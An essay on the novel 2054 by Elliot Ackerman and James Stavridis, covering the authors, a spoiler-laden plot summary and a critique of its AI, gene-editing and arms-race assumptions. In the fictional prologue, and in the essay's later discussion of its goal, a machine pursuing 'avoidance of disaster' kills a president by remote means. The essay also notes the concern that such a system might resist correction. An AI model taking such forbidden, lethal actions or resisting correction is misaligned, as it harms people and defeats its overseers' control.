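# 2054: Elliot Ackerman and James Stavridis's novel of AI and American breakdown

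## The authors, the earlier war and the purpose of the book

*2054* is a political thriller by Elliot Ackerman, a novelist and former Marine, and James Stavridis, a retired admiral who commanded NATO's forces. An American president collapses during a speech and dies, apparently because someone or something has altered his cells from a distance. The United States then slides towards civil war while several countries race to join human and machine intelligence. The novel runs to 304 pages, according to Publishers Weekly's review. Penguin Press published it on 12 March 2024, exactly thirty years before its first chapter takes place.

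*2054* is the middle book of a trilogy, between *2034* (2021), about a war with China, and *2084* (2026), about a war over climate. Stavridis told Publishers Weekly that the plan goes back about a decade, when he saw three big problems ahead for the century: relations with China, cybersecurity and AI, and climate. The American civil conflict, the other half of *2054*, "kind of came along later", he said on Intercontinental Exchange's podcast *Novels from Negronis*.

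### Two careers and a shared draft

Stavridis spent thirty-seven years in the Navy. He led US Southern Command, which oversees American military operations in Latin America and the Caribbean, and then served as NATO's Supreme Allied Commander from 2009 until he retired in 2013. For the next five years he was dean of the Fletcher School of Law and Diplomacy at Tufts University. He still advises the government and holds a high security clearance, and he told Publishers Weekly that keeping well away from classified material was the hardest part of turning his career into fiction. The sources he names for the novel's technology are public: a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and news articles about gene editing that kept appearing while he and Ackerman wrote.

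Ackerman served eight years in the Marine Corps, did five tours in Iraq and Afghanistan, and worked with the CIA's paramilitary arm, the Special Activities Division. He later spent a year as a White House Fellow, working with senior officials. By the time he joined Stavridis's project he had published three novels, including *Dark at the Crossing*, a finalist for the National Book Award. He had also been chief operating officer of Americans Elect, an organisation founded by his father that tried to choose a presidential candidate for 2012 through a national online primary. That experience bears on *2054*, in which an independent has won the White House and built a new party around himself. As for the novel's civil war, Ackerman said on Audible's *In the Room with Peter Bergen* that he had learned from years in societies that had broken down "how thin a veneer civilization is", and that Americans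 have no special protection.

Some of the characters share details of the authors' lives. In a book talk, Carnegie Council's *2054, with Elliot Ackerman and Admiral James Stavridis* (2024), Stavridis said he feels closest to John "Bunt" Hendrickson. Hendrickson is an admiral, a Fletcher graduate and a veteran of the National Security Council staff. He is not tall, and he got his nickname because all he can do on a softball field is bunt. Stavridis said all of this is true of him too. In the opening chapter of Ackerman and Stavridis's *2054* (2024), Hendrickson has retired from the Navy and is White House chief of staff. Hendrickson's goddaughter and subordinate, Julia Hunt, is a Marine major. Her adoptive mother, Sarah Hunt, was the naval commander at the centre of *2034*, and in that book she led Destroyer Squadron 21, which Stavridis once commanded. Sandy Chowdhury, a harried official in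 the first book, has since made a fortune in private equity, the business in which Stavridis now works as a vice chair of the Carlyle Group. Ackerman said in Tufts Now's *Could This Cause World War III?* (2021) that he also saw something of himself in Chowdhury, because both had held mid-level government jobs and gone through a divorce.

The Los Angeles Times' *How an admiral and a war vet-turned-novelist teamed up* (2021) traces the partnership to the autumn of 2018, when Stavridis took an idea for a novel to Scott Moyers, his editor at Penguin Press. Moyers replied that Stavridis was no novelist but that he knew one, Ackerman, who was already Stavridis's friend from the Fletcher School. Ackerman hesitated because he had never written with anyone and was not keen to argue over adjectives with a former Supreme Allied Commander. They agreed to try one chapter.

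They have kept to the same routine since. They hold long story meetings and outline a chapter in detail, and then Ackerman usually writes the first draft, with notes on what he hopes Stavridis will fill in. They pass the chapter back and forth until both trust it before starting the next. Stavridis supplies more of the geopolitics and Ackerman more of the prose, but the division is not strict. In Tufts Now's *It's 2054, and Civil War Seems Near* (2024), Ackerman recalled a draft in which a character of doubtful loyalties was reading a trashy pulp novel. Stavridis suggested that the character also read Tocqueville's *Democracy in America*, to show his ambivalence. ChatGPT was released while they were working on the book, but they did not use it. The attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 also happened during the writing.

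### The war in *2034*

The America of *2054* is still recovering from the war in the first novel, *2034*, which the Asian Review of Books recounts at length in its review. In March 2034, American destroyers patrolling the South China Sea go to the aid of a burning Chinese trawler, the *Wén Rui*, which is bait, and find advanced communications equipment aboard. Chinese cyber weapons cut the ships' communications, and the Chinese navy sinks two destroyers and then 37 ships of the force that Washington sends in reply. Iran captures an American fighter and its pilot, Russia cuts undersea cables carrying American internet traffic, and China moves against Taiwan. The American president orders a nuclear strike on the port of Zhanjiang, and China destroys San Diego and Galveston in response. The president then sends aircraft against three more cities. India, trying to force an end to the war, shoots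 most of them down, but one pilot reaches Shanghai and dies in the attack, which kills more than 30 million people. The New Delhi Peace Accords follow, and the United Nations moves to Mumbai. Both combatants are badly damaged and neither dominates the world any longer; American University's *Book Review of 2034* describes India as the only viable power left.

Summaries disagree about the Chinese cities. Kirkus Reviews' *2054* names Shanghai and Shenzhen, but Shenzhen appears to be a mistake. The other two reviews just named both give Zhanjiang, as does Nelson's *Book Review*, written for an American military journal. Woodson's *Book Review*, in the same journal, describes the first target as the Chinese navy's headquarters for the South China Sea, which fits Zhanjiang but not Shenzhen. The death toll there is less certain. Nelson and Woodson both give 10 million, while the interviewer for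 Tufts Now said 7 million.

Twenty years after the war, Galveston has been rebuilt and freighters queue outside it, but people are still bitter. In the first chapter, a flight attendant whose brother died with the Seventh Fleet watches the president, Ángel Castro, honour the war's veterans and hopes that he chokes. Castro has disparaged the people behind the war for most of his career. He has also held office for ten years, which his allies defend by pointing to the still precarious recovery. The authors thus use the war to explain, within the story, why an American president will not leave office.

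### Cautionary fiction

Stavridis calls the trilogy cautionary fiction, meaning stories that show a disaster so that readers will act to avoid it, rather than predictions. His models come from the Cold War. In Nevil Shute's *On the Beach* (1957), the last survivors of a nuclear war wait in Australia for the fallout to reach them. In *Fail-Safe* (1962), by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, a technical fault sends American bombers to Moscow, and the president can prevent a general war only by ordering the destruction of New York in return. In *The Third World War*, from the late 1970s, Sir John Hackett, a retired British general, describes a Soviet attack on western Europe. Hackett's method differed from that of Ackerman and Stavridis. When a London publisher wanted a soldier to write speculative military fiction, he agreed on condition that he could gather a team of experts to work out the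 plot, according to War Room's *Past Visions of Future Wars*, a podcast of the US Army War College.

Stavridis lists Tom Clancy's *Red Storm Rising* among his models, but he told a Carnegie Council audience that comparisons with Clancy make his head explode. He objects that Clancy has good guys who win in the last fifteen minutes, whereas the only villain in *2034* is war.

Both authors think the Cold War books did some good. On Audible, Stavridis said that literature helped to prevent a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Ackerman says that because both governments had made the effort to imagine such a war, they agreed it would be horrible, though they agreed on little else. He told Trudy Rubin, a columnist at the *Philadelphia Inquirer*, that the United States had failed to imagine Pearl Harbor, the attacks of 11 September and the pandemic.

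The theory is attractive but hard to test, because both sides also had arsenals that made war close to suicidal, and nobody can know how the Cold War would have gone without the novels. Rubin (2021), in *An admiral and a novelist want you to imagine a nuclear war*, touches on another difficulty when she compares *2034* with its predecessors. Shute's readers had seen what an atomic bomb did to Hiroshima, but a novelist who wants to frighten people about AI has no comparable catastrophe to point to and must invent one.

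The authors do make some predictions, and they stand by the broad trends. When Publishers Weekly asked how *2034* could survive its reference to a one-term Pence presidency, Stavridis replied in military terms that the strategic themes have to hold up, readers will forgive some errors at the operational level, and the tactical details are hit or miss. By that standard, it is fair to judge *2054* on whether its rivalries and technologies are plausible, but not on whether a particular president will die in a particular year. In KMUW's *In '2084,' authors fictionalize global threats as a real world warning* (2026), Ackerman said the books aim to speculate about the worst outcomes for people who are not alert to the dangers.

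Stavridis, who had already written nine works of nonfiction, gave the Carnegie Council three reasons for writing a novel. Readers think more deeply about ideas presented through characters. A novelist also escapes what he calls the straitjacket of nonfiction, in which every claim needs a footnote and someone will check it twenty years later. Finally, fiction has a larger audience. He said a wonderful policy book might find a thousand readers, while he estimated that 300,000 or 400,000 people had read *2034*. On Audible he spoke more loosely of hundreds of thousands of copies sold and perhaps a million to come, and joked that 117 people would have read a factual version. His host, Peter Bergen, doubted that the audience would have been so small, since a talk by Stavridis on global security had drawn more than 700,000 viewers.

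Ackerman and Stavridis chose to explain very little of the technology in *2054*. Stavridis thinks long explanations distract readers and invite them to object that no such device could exist by 2054. Ackerman compares the book to a historical novel, whose author would not stop to describe how people baked bread. Leaving out the explanations keeps the story moving, but without them or footnotes, readers have few ways to judge how real the danger is.

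### What "singularity" means here

The singularity, a term with at least two meanings, is the technology that drives the plot. Ackerman and Stavridis take their meaning from Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who appears as a character in the novel and whose *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) supplies its epigraph. Kurzweil describes the singularity as a coming period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. The central change he predicts is a merger of humans with machines. He argues that each generation of tools helps people build the next, so computing power grows exponentially, and genetics and nanotechnology advance along with it. Eventually, microscopic devices in the brain will connect human thought to computers. The machine part of a person's mind will then keep growing while the biological part does not, until there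 is little meaningful distinction between human and machine. Kurzweil put the date at 2045, nine years before the events of the novel.

The intelligence explosion is an older idea and does not require a merger. I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker, argued in 1965 that if people built a machine that far surpassed any human at every intellectual task, it could also design a better machine. That machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

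Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, linked this argument to the word "singularity" in a 1993 essay. He used the word for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence arrives and people can no longer foresee what comes next. Vinge thought that enhanced humans, as well as machines, might reach that level of intelligence, and Kurzweil also expected machines to improve their own designs, so the two accounts overlap. But in Kurzweil's account the change makes people into something more, while in Good's argument they stay as they are and their future depends on whether the machine remains under control.

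The two senses of "singularity" are easily confused. On Audible, Stavridis described it as a merger of biology, engineering and cyber, and moments later the narrator defined it as the point at which AI overtakes all human intelligence and escapes control, crediting Vinge. Ackerman and Stavridis use the word in the merger sense. On Intercontinental Exchange's podcast, Ackerman spoke of a world in which nobody can tell a molecule from a microchip. He also cited a line that Kurzweil's book takes from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, that robots will inherit the earth but they will be our children. He said this is why the trilogy follows families, and why the daughters of two admirals who fought each other in *2034* are at the centre of *2054*.

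## The story: a president's death, a cover-up and a search in the Amazon

*2054* has a short prologue, seven chapters and a coda. The chapters cut between characters in brief scenes, each headed with its time and place, so the reader often sees several people learn of the same event within minutes. This section reveals the ending, so readers who don't want to know it can skip to the next one.

### The voice in the prologue

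The prologue, "Sentience", takes place on 5 March 2051, three years before the rest of the book. Its heading gives an IP address instead of a place, though no real machine could have this address because one of its four numbers is 878 and the maximum is 255. The text is a page and a half of fragments, broken up by slashes and symbols, in which a machine seems to wake and assess its situation. It tries several pronouns before it arrives at "human!" and then "machine". It has access to trillions of facts and can run through every possible outcome. It describes its mission as "avoidance of disaster" and, immediately afterwards, as "optimized disaster".

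The machine then picks out one person, alters the structure of that person's cells and makes them multiply instantly. It builds up a mass, shifts it slightly and waits for "the moment of maximum impact", when there will be a crowd. It stops the flow, presumably of blood, and the person dies. The machine withdraws to consider which of its infinite options to use next, and the passage ends with an instruction to repeat.

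Ackerman and Stavridis don't name the machine or the victim, but President Ángel Castro collapses in front of a crowd about ten pages later, so the reader has a good idea of the cause before anyone in the White House does. The date is odd because, if the cells multiply instantly, there is no reason for the machine to start three years early. The prologue could describe either a plan or the killing itself, and it doesn't reveal where the mission came from.

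### 12 March 2054

The first chapter opens with Sandy Chowdhury, who has a weak heart and is flying home to die. He has just handed his daughter Ashni the chairmanship of the Tandava Group, a private equity firm that manages hundreds of billions of dollars. Ackerman told the Carnegie Council that the name refers to a Hindu ritual dance of creation and destruction, which is roughly how he sees the firm's business. A cardiologist in New Delhi has put a device in Chowdhury's wrist that dispenses serotonin when he needs calming. The same doctor offered him a chip that would project the news onto his retina, but Chowdhury did not want any more technology in his body and wears a bracelet for that instead. Many of Ashni's friends are getting the chip, and she cannot see why he minds. She tells him, "Microchips, molecules, it's all the same," which is roughly the novel's idea of the singularity.

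At the White House, Major Julia Hunt stands at attention before her boss and godfather, John "Bunt" Hendrickson, the chief of staff. She has let Senator Nat Shriver see an intelligence assessment of remote gene editing, the novel's invented technology for using software to change a living person's cells from a distance. As vice chair of the Senate intelligence committee, Shriver had every right to read it, but he belongs to the opposition. Hendrickson is sure Shriver will leak it and points out that the intelligence comes from a single source. Hunt believes she did nothing wrong. To avoid Hendrickson's eye, she looks over his shoulder at the news on his computer.

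Hendrickson has rescued Julia before. As a young officer at the Marine barracks in Washington, she broke a colonel's jaw with a beer mug after he told her she might do better if she found a boyfriend. Hendrickson hushed it up and moved her to his own staff, where he could watch her. He has known her since she was nine, when his friend Sarah Hunt, the naval commander from *2034*, adopted her. Julia's parents were migrant workers who died in the nuclear attack on San Diego, and she once blamed Sarah for their deaths. Kirkus Reviews describes Julia as born in China, but nothing in the opening chapter suggests this.

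Shriver has spent the past hour in a hotel in Tysons Corner, outside Washington, with Lily Bao, the daughter of Lin Bao, a Chinese admiral who dies in *2034*. She came to the United States as a girl and has made a fortune in private equity, but she still makes the bed in every hotel room because she used to help her mother, who worked as a maid. Shriver is single but keeps the affair secret because he fears his enemies will use her against him. He has many enemies because a growing number of Americans think he could end one-party rule.

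Before they went to bed, Shriver asked Lily whether she had come across anyone working on remote gene editing when she was at Tandava. She said several of the companies she managed there were trying to develop it, hoping to make whole populations resistant to disease as easily as a phone updates its software. As far as she knew, none had succeeded. When he left, he told her he loved her. She replied "I know", partly because she thought a successful politician must be a skilled manipulator.

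These scenes connect most of the main characters to the weapon before anyone knows it has been used. Hunt gave the assessment to Shriver, who took his questions to Lily. She had learned about the technology at Chowdhury's firm.

Castro, meanwhile, is giving a speech in San Diego to mark twenty years since the incident that began the war. He is in his third term. A Goodreads reviewer points out that the country must have repealed the Twenty-second Amendment, which allows a president to win only two elections. Castro's supporters in the American Dream Party call themselves Dreamers and consider him the most consequential president since Washington. The Democratic-Republican Party, formed from what is left of the two old parties, opposes them. Its supporters are known as Truthers, and their slogan is "Because he can't leave Washington, he will never be Washington."

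Castro drops his usual scorn for the people behind the war and praises its veterans by name, including Sarah Hunt. Chowdhury, watching on the plane, assumes Castro wants a fourth term and needs the veterans' votes. The president is sweating and coughing. He gets as far as "I wish to announce", coughs again, and soon afterwards falls forward, clutching his chest, without having said what the announcement was. Julia Hunt sees this on Hendrickson's screen, but he is too busy reprimanding her to listen. When she shouts "Uncle Bunt!", he turns round and sees the Secret Service carrying the president away.

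### The Department of Press

The White House physician, who is with Castro in San Diego, tells Hendrickson by phone that the president has had a near-catastrophic heart attack but is stable. The physician swears at length when Karen Slake, the secretary of press, who is listening to the call, asks how soon Castro can appear on camera.

Slake runs the new Department of Press and is the only cabinet member with an office in the West Wing. Stavridis told the Carnegie Council that he and Ackerman deliberately gave her a title to match the secretary of defense. Her staff have already begun to edit the footage of the speech, alter it digitally and feed it to social networks and news organisations. They are also using algorithms to bury any report that the president is ill. With the help of a few loyal news anchors, Slake expects to persuade the country within hours that Castro gave a rousing speech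 and then stumbled at the lectern. In case that is not enough, she has asked Homeland Security for stories about suspicious people detained at the border, because terrorism and crime by immigrants are reliable distractions.

By the time Chowdhury's plane lands in New York, less than forty minutes after the collapse, the news on his bracelet is full of experts who agree that Castro is exhausted from too much travel. Only a few notorious Truthers on social media say, correctly, that he has had a serious health crisis. Anyone who later learns that the government and its experts lied while the supposed cranks told the truth has little reason to trust an official account of how the president died, and this distrust helps explain what follows.

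The airport is tense too. Passengers no longer need passports, because screens scan their faces as a moving walkway carries them past. Stavridis has called this his favourite invention in the book and said that nobody makes travellers look into a camera. Armed agents normally stay behind a two-way mirror, but on this day they are pacing beside the walkway as if hunting for someone. One orders Chowdhury to keep his eyes on the screen.

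Back at the White House, Hendrickson asks Slake what they will do if Castro dies and people discover that she has been feeding them a story. She has not thought about this. After a moment she answers, "we simply tell them another story." Then Shriver calls Julia Hunt.

Castro dies a short time later, and the administration reluctantly admits it. According to Publishers Weekly, his death exposes the deception over the footage and worsens the country's divisions.

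### Dreamers and Truthers

The president's body shows signs of something stranger than a heart attack. Publishers Weekly reports a mysterious growth on his heart, which fits the "mass" in the prologue. Mal Warwick on Books, a review site, describes a hugely enlarged organ that no longer resembles a heart. Penguin's synopsis calls the death a remote assassination, but nobody in the government dares to use the word "assassination" in public.

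Castro had seemed healthy, and *'2054' Is a Novel of the New Atomic Bomb* (2024), an article on Military.com, describes Americans who demand answers and are ready to fight one another over them. Ackerman told the Carnegie Council that some people in the novel think Castro was murdered, others think he simply died, and both groups are willing to take to the streets. He compared the book to *Julius Caesar*, with a piece of technology in place of the dagger. Shakespeare's conspirators kill Caesar in front of the Senate and defend the murder to the crowd, but Castro's killer is invisible, so each party can choose its own explanation.

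Shriver becomes the leader of the Truthers. Trent Wisecarver, the Speaker of the House, is another important figure in Washington. Mal Warwick on Books calls him the most hawkish of the administration's obstructors, though the review is not wholly reliable, since it renames Lily Bao "Iris" and makes her Chowdhury's girlfriend. Together, the politicians bring the country close to civil war.

Caltrider (2023), a former Marine, writes in *First Look*, an early review, that American commanders must then choose between joining attempted coups in Washington and crushing them. He adds that the Marines at the barracks in the capital play a significant part. Julia Hunt was serving there when she hit the colonel, so what seems a comic detail in the first chapter also introduces the unit that matters later.

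Several Goodreads reviewers recount that the struggle between the parties leads to an insurrection in the Capitol. The struggle also seems to affect the lovers. One reviewer describes a woman in a holding cell slapping the lover she believes has betrayed her. He does not name the pair, but Lily Bao and Shriver are the obvious candidates, and Lily had suspected from the start that Shriver was capable of deceiving her.

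### The search for Kurzweil

While the parties fight over the president's death, a smaller group of officials, scientists and investors tries to find out who made remote gene editing work. They suspect that it is only one result of a much larger breakthrough, and they want to consult Ray Kurzweil, who predicted that breakthrough. The novel's Kurzweil is 106, as the real one would be in March 2054. He was last known to be at an outpost in the Brazilian Amazon, where he has reportedly been hiding for years. The White House sends Julia Hunt to find him, and everyone she asks tells her that Kurzweil has the answers.

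She has competition from Japan, Brazil and Nigeria, which are leading powers in this part of the story and all want to reach the singularity first. A Nigerian financier also influences American politics. Private money is as deeply involved as governments, and Ackerman describes governments in the novel as a propellant for the technologies they choose to bet on, with firms such as Tandava doing much of the work.

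B.T., the scientist among the main characters, is a Japanese American and a keen gambler, so casinos appear repeatedly in the book. Ackerman said he and Stavridis wanted an appetite for risk to run through the whole story, from the gaming tables to presidents' decisions. Some characters don't want to win the technological race, and one Goodreads reviewer identifies the novel's heroes as the members of a secret conspiracy to slow the technology down.

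At one point three of the main characters are in rural Brazil and cannot communicate with anyone. The reviewer who raised the Twenty-second Amendment also finds this too convenient in a world with satellite networks. But their isolation keeps the people closest to an answer away from Washington, where the quarrel over Castro's death is turning violent.

### How it ends

Sarah Hunt connects the two halves of the plot. She is dead when the novel begins, apparently by suicide, and Julia has replaced her as the central character. But according to a Goodreads reviewer, Sarah has lived on as the singularity, brings about peace in the United States, stays in touch with her daughter and can influence people's dreams. The reviewer wishes the novel had explained how she does this.

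Stavridis's remarks fit that account, although he was trying not to give the ending away. He told the Carnegie Council that several important things come to the characters in dreams, and quoted Prospero's line from *The Tempest* that we are such stuff as dreams are made on. He also said that Slake manipulates the public in a fairly traditional way, but that by the end of the book something "very untraditional" that depends on AI is changing perceptions throughout the country. The coda's title, "Dreampolitik", also fits the account.

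If so, the country escapes civil war through a more intimate influence than the one that helped cause the crisis. Slake could change only what people saw on their screens, and they could still find out that she had lied, whereas a dream is much harder to check. The reviewer who describes the ending still calls it the best outcome anyone could hope for in a country about to fight over a presidency.

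The killer's identity is less clear. Mal Warwick on Books concludes that the breakthrough to the singularity produced remote gene editing, but cannot tell whether the force behind the assassination was human or artificial. In the fairly happy coda, the main characters look back on events.

The peace does not last. Publishers Weekly's review of the third novel, *2084*, reports that civil unrest has led Florida to secede. Julia Hunt has left the Marines and become a diplomatic envoy. A new character, Jake Shriver, feels torn between his American and Chinese heritage, which suggests that Lily Bao and Nat Shriver had a child.

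## What the novel assumes about AI, rivalry between states and American politics

The plot of *2054* depends on five assumptions. Humans and computers merge by the middle of the century. Software can change a living person's genes remotely. The first country to achieve the merger beats all the others, so every country has to race. Governments lead that race. And a democracy whose citizens cannot agree on facts drifts towards civil war, although its institutions survive. Ackerman and Stavridis have defended most of these ideas in interviews, and some are much more plausible than others.

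### A merger by mid-century

The novel, as quoted by Fox News, defines the singularity as an "intelligence explosion" that packs thousands of years of biological evolution into months or weeks, as human and machine learning join in "a single consciousness". Ackerman and Stavridis thus treat a sudden leap in ability and a merger with machines as one event.

Kurzweil predicts that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything a human can, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). The order matters because he expects superhuman AI to help build the connection. It would extend the outer part of the brain with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, according to *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Publishers Weekly's review of his latest book. In 2010 Kurzweil rated his own forecasts 86 per cent accurate,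 though *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that some independent estimates are much lower.

The short forecasts of late 2026 concern his earlier date. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 per cent, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). By this he means an AI that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can. If it arrives by then, it will have existed for about a quarter of a century when President Castro collapses.

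The novel's Washington shows little sign of AI that can do an analyst's job. Slake's staff doctor the footage, and the intelligence on remote gene editing comes from a single source. One Goodreads reviewer noticed laptops and landlines alongside the holograms. Stavridis told the Carnegie Council that he and Ackerman had considered and rejected a gadget-filled future like that of *The Jetsons*. But an AI analyst is more than a gadget, because it would change who works in government and whom the president asks for advice.

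The merger itself is much further off. The implant that Neuralink put into its first human patient in January 2024 had 1,024 electrodes and let a paralysed man move a cursor, while a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Legg's forecast does not imply that anyone will close that gap by 2054, unless AI does most of the engineering. The novel is more convincing on how people might merge with machines without ever deciding to. Chowdhury accepts an implant for his heart, and his daughter's friends get the wrist chip because the bracelet is ugly. His daughter tells him that the display is "practically an extension of your body anyway".

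The goal of the machine in the prologue is harder to identify. Its mission is to avoid disaster, which at once becomes "optimized disaster". This resembles a common worry in AI safety, that a system given a broad goal will pursue it by means its makers would have forbidden. Such a system might kill a president to keep the country stable, although in the novel the death nearly starts a war. The killer might also be a merged mind with human motives, or a person using the machine as a weapon. Each possibility calls for a different defence. Police can hunt an assassin, and engineers can correct a badly chosen goal before they release a system, but a machine with its own purposes may resist both. Ackerman told Tufts Now that readers discover what killed Castro, but the reviewer for Mal Warwick on Books could not tell.

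### Editing genes from a distance

In NPR's *In new novel '2054', technology is advancing*, Stavridis explained the novel's weapon. He said that the body constantly replaces its cells, and that someone who could remotely intervene in that process could change it very quickly. The weapon targets the president's heart.

The heart is an awkward choice because its muscle cells are rarely replaced. In *Evidence for Cardiomyocyte Renewal in Humans*, Bergmann and colleagues (2009) dated these cells using the radioactive carbon that nuclear tests had left in the atmosphere. They found that a 25-year-old replaces about 1 per cent of them a year and a 75-year-old less than half of 1 per cent. Cells also cannot multiply instantly, as they do in the prologue. One cell needs thirty doublings to produce a lump of a billion cells, which weighs about a gram. Human cells in a laboratory dish usually take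 about a day to double, so the lump would take about a month to form, and most real tumours grow far more slowly. Slow growth would explain, though, why the prologue takes place three years before the speech.

The larger problem is delivery, because a gene editor has to get inside the cell. The editor is a molecule, usually a protein that a short strand of RNA guides to a particular stretch of DNA. *Patient-Specific In Vivo Gene Editing to Treat a Rare Genetic Disease* (Musunuru and colleagues, 2025) describes the treatment of a baby in Philadelphia whose liver could not clear ammonia from his blood because of a fault in one gene. Within about six months the researchers designed an editor for his mutation. They packed the RNA instructions for making the editor, together with the guide, into tiny droplets of fat and infused them into a vein. The liver readily absorbs such droplets, which is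 one reason liver diseases are among the first that doctors have treated this way. After two doses the boy could eat more protein and needed half as much of one of his medicines.

Another Goodreads reviewer traces the novel's weapon to confused fears about mRNA vaccines and nanotechnology. The Philadelphia team did use messenger RNA and nanoparticles, but had to give them to the child through a drip, since a computer can help design a gene editor but cannot send it through the air.

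Ackerman and Stavridis could have made the idea more plausible with a device they had already invented. Chowdhury's implant releases a chemical into his body. If a similar device held a supply of editing molecules and accepted commands over a network, an intruder could trigger it. A similar risk led the US Food and Drug Administration to announce a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers in 2017, because a nearby attacker might have been able to reprogram them. However, nothing in the opening chapter suggests that Castro had an implant.

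The general claim that AI speeds up biology is much easier to defend. In *Design of highly functional genome editors by modelling CRISPR–Cas sequences*, Ruffolo and colleagues (2025) trained language models on the sequences of natural gene-editing proteins and used them to design new ones. One of the new proteins edited DNA in human cells about as well as the standard tool. A reader can therefore dismiss remote gene editing and still worry about molecules that someone might design with AI's help and deliver by ordinary means.

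### A race with one winner

Ackerman told the Carnegie Council that whoever dominates AI and reaches the merger first will have a vast advantage. He called this a "zero-sum game", which makes it a matter for great powers. He also told Fox News that technology could soon matter more than military or economic strength. In *'2054' Is a Novel of the New Atomic Bomb*, Stavridis compared the moment to the dawn of the nuclear age, and on Audible he described AI as a race the United States has to win. He thought the American lead was shrinking because China was putting in more resources. NPR's interviewer recalled that in *2034* the best answer to an enemy's technology was to do without technology. Stavridis replied that this time "you have to match your opponent's technology", because nobody can stand aside and hope.

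In the novel, war has ended the dominance of the United States and China, and Japan, Brazil, Nigeria and India matter as much. Ackerman told the Carnegie Council that he and Stavridis had followed population trends and the growth of biotechnology. Japan is the exception, since its population is shrinking, but Stavridis admires its plan to make up for this with robots and AI. He doubts that the Europeans or the Russians will do the same, and thinks the Americans probably won't either. In a passage quoted by Fox News, Japan sells its technology to the vast Indian market. One Goodreads reader nevertheless complains that India, so powerful at the end of *2034*, hardly appears as a country, and that the authors never properly explain Nigeria's rise.

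Population is a weak guide here. The United Nations expects Nigeria to have more than 350 million people by mid-century, but Brazil's statistics agency projected in 2024 that the country's population would peak in 2041. AI also depends on chips and electricity. Pilz and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI systems they counted, and China 15 per cent. The novel's balance of power is plausible mainly because a nuclear war has ruined both countries.

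Whether the winner takes everything depends on how fast the technology grows. Suppose two countries are six months apart and their abilities double every year. The leader is then about 1.4 times as capable, which is useful but hardly decisive. If abilities double every month, a six-month lead makes it 64 times as capable. Ackerman's argument therefore depends on the explosive growth in the novel's definition and on the leader keeping its methods secret.

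The history of the atomic bomb offers little support for this view. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949 with the help of spies inside the American project. During those four years, the American monopoly did not keep the Soviet Union out of eastern Europe or prevent the blockade of Berlin. The American scientists had also started their work because they feared a German bomb, but late in 1944 Allied investigators found that Germany was nowhere near building one.

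"Zero-sum" is the wrong term too. In a zero-sum game one side's loss is always the other side's gain, so there is no result that both would want to avoid. Both countries would want to avoid a machine that escapes control, and both had reason to avoid the war in *2034*, which neither won. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a contest in which each team can move faster by taking fewer precautions. In their model, more teams and greater hostility between them can make a disaster more likely. Even a country that expects to win such a race has a reason to want it to be slower.

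American and Chinese officials held a first formal dialogue on the dangers of AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI under human control, as Catherine Thorbecke recounts in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). These talks show that rivals can recognise a common danger, though neither government has promised to slow AI development. Stavridis's language has also changed somewhat since 2024.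 In the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library's *Admiral Stavridis on NATO and the World of 2084* (2026), he said that working with China to control AI would be "a really good idea".

The sequel, *2084*, which NetGalley lists for 12 May 2026, offers another argument against a single winner. Thirty years after the singularity, no country rules the rest. The United States and China are now allies, fighting a coalition led by Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil. In *War, Climate, and AI Collide in "2084"*, Zacks, a former CIA officer, explains that an AI called Beginner's Mind, run from India, plans the coalition's campaign. At the decisive moment, an Indonesian commander changes the AI's plan because he can guess how the enemy will read it. Intelligence from a human source then sets off events the AI had not foreseen. Zacks concludes that AI alone cannot guarantee victory, which is hard to reconcile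 with what Ackerman said about getting there first.

### Who is driving

Tatiana Serafin, one of the hosts at the Carnegie Council, questioned the prominence of governments in the book. She said the news was full of Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and technology companies, and her students felt that "my friend TikTok" was in charge. Ackerman pointed to Chowdhury's private equity firm, the Tandava Group, but he thought states would eventually take over because the stakes were so high. Serafin's co-host, Nikolas Gvosdev, found this believable. He said that after about thirty years of leaving such things to Silicon Valley, people in Washington were again comfortable talking about industrial policy.

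The first chapter fits Serafin's view better than Ackerman's. The CIA's assessment is titled "Advances in Remote Gene Editing Among State and Non-State Actors", so the agency already suspects that private groups are involved. Senator Shriver learns more about the state of the field from Lily Bao, who used to manage some of the companies, and the White House spends the morning worrying about a leak.

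In 2026 private companies are plainly ahead of government. The Manhattan Project cost the American government about $2 billion, or roughly $30 billion in today's money. Amazon alone planned to spend about $220 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Private laboratories also make discoveries that directly concern national security. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they had told the US government first (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, 2026). Stavridis had warned on Audible that if America lost the AI race just as quantum computers arrived, its systems would be completely vulnerable. He was thinking of a hostile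 state, but two American companies found these weaknesses, and they did so without a quantum computer.

States still have the power to take charge, and a war like the one in *2034* might well push them to do it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for some of this, proposing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the government be able to block risky training. For now, though, a more realistic version of the novel would have given the head of an AI company a seat next to Hendrickson's.

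### A country without agreed facts

Ackerman told the Carnegie Council that once the line between biology and machines becomes porous, so does the line between the reality people live in and the one others manufacture for them. He sees this beginning with Americans who follow entirely different news, and asks how a democracy can work when its citizens have no basic agreement about what is true.

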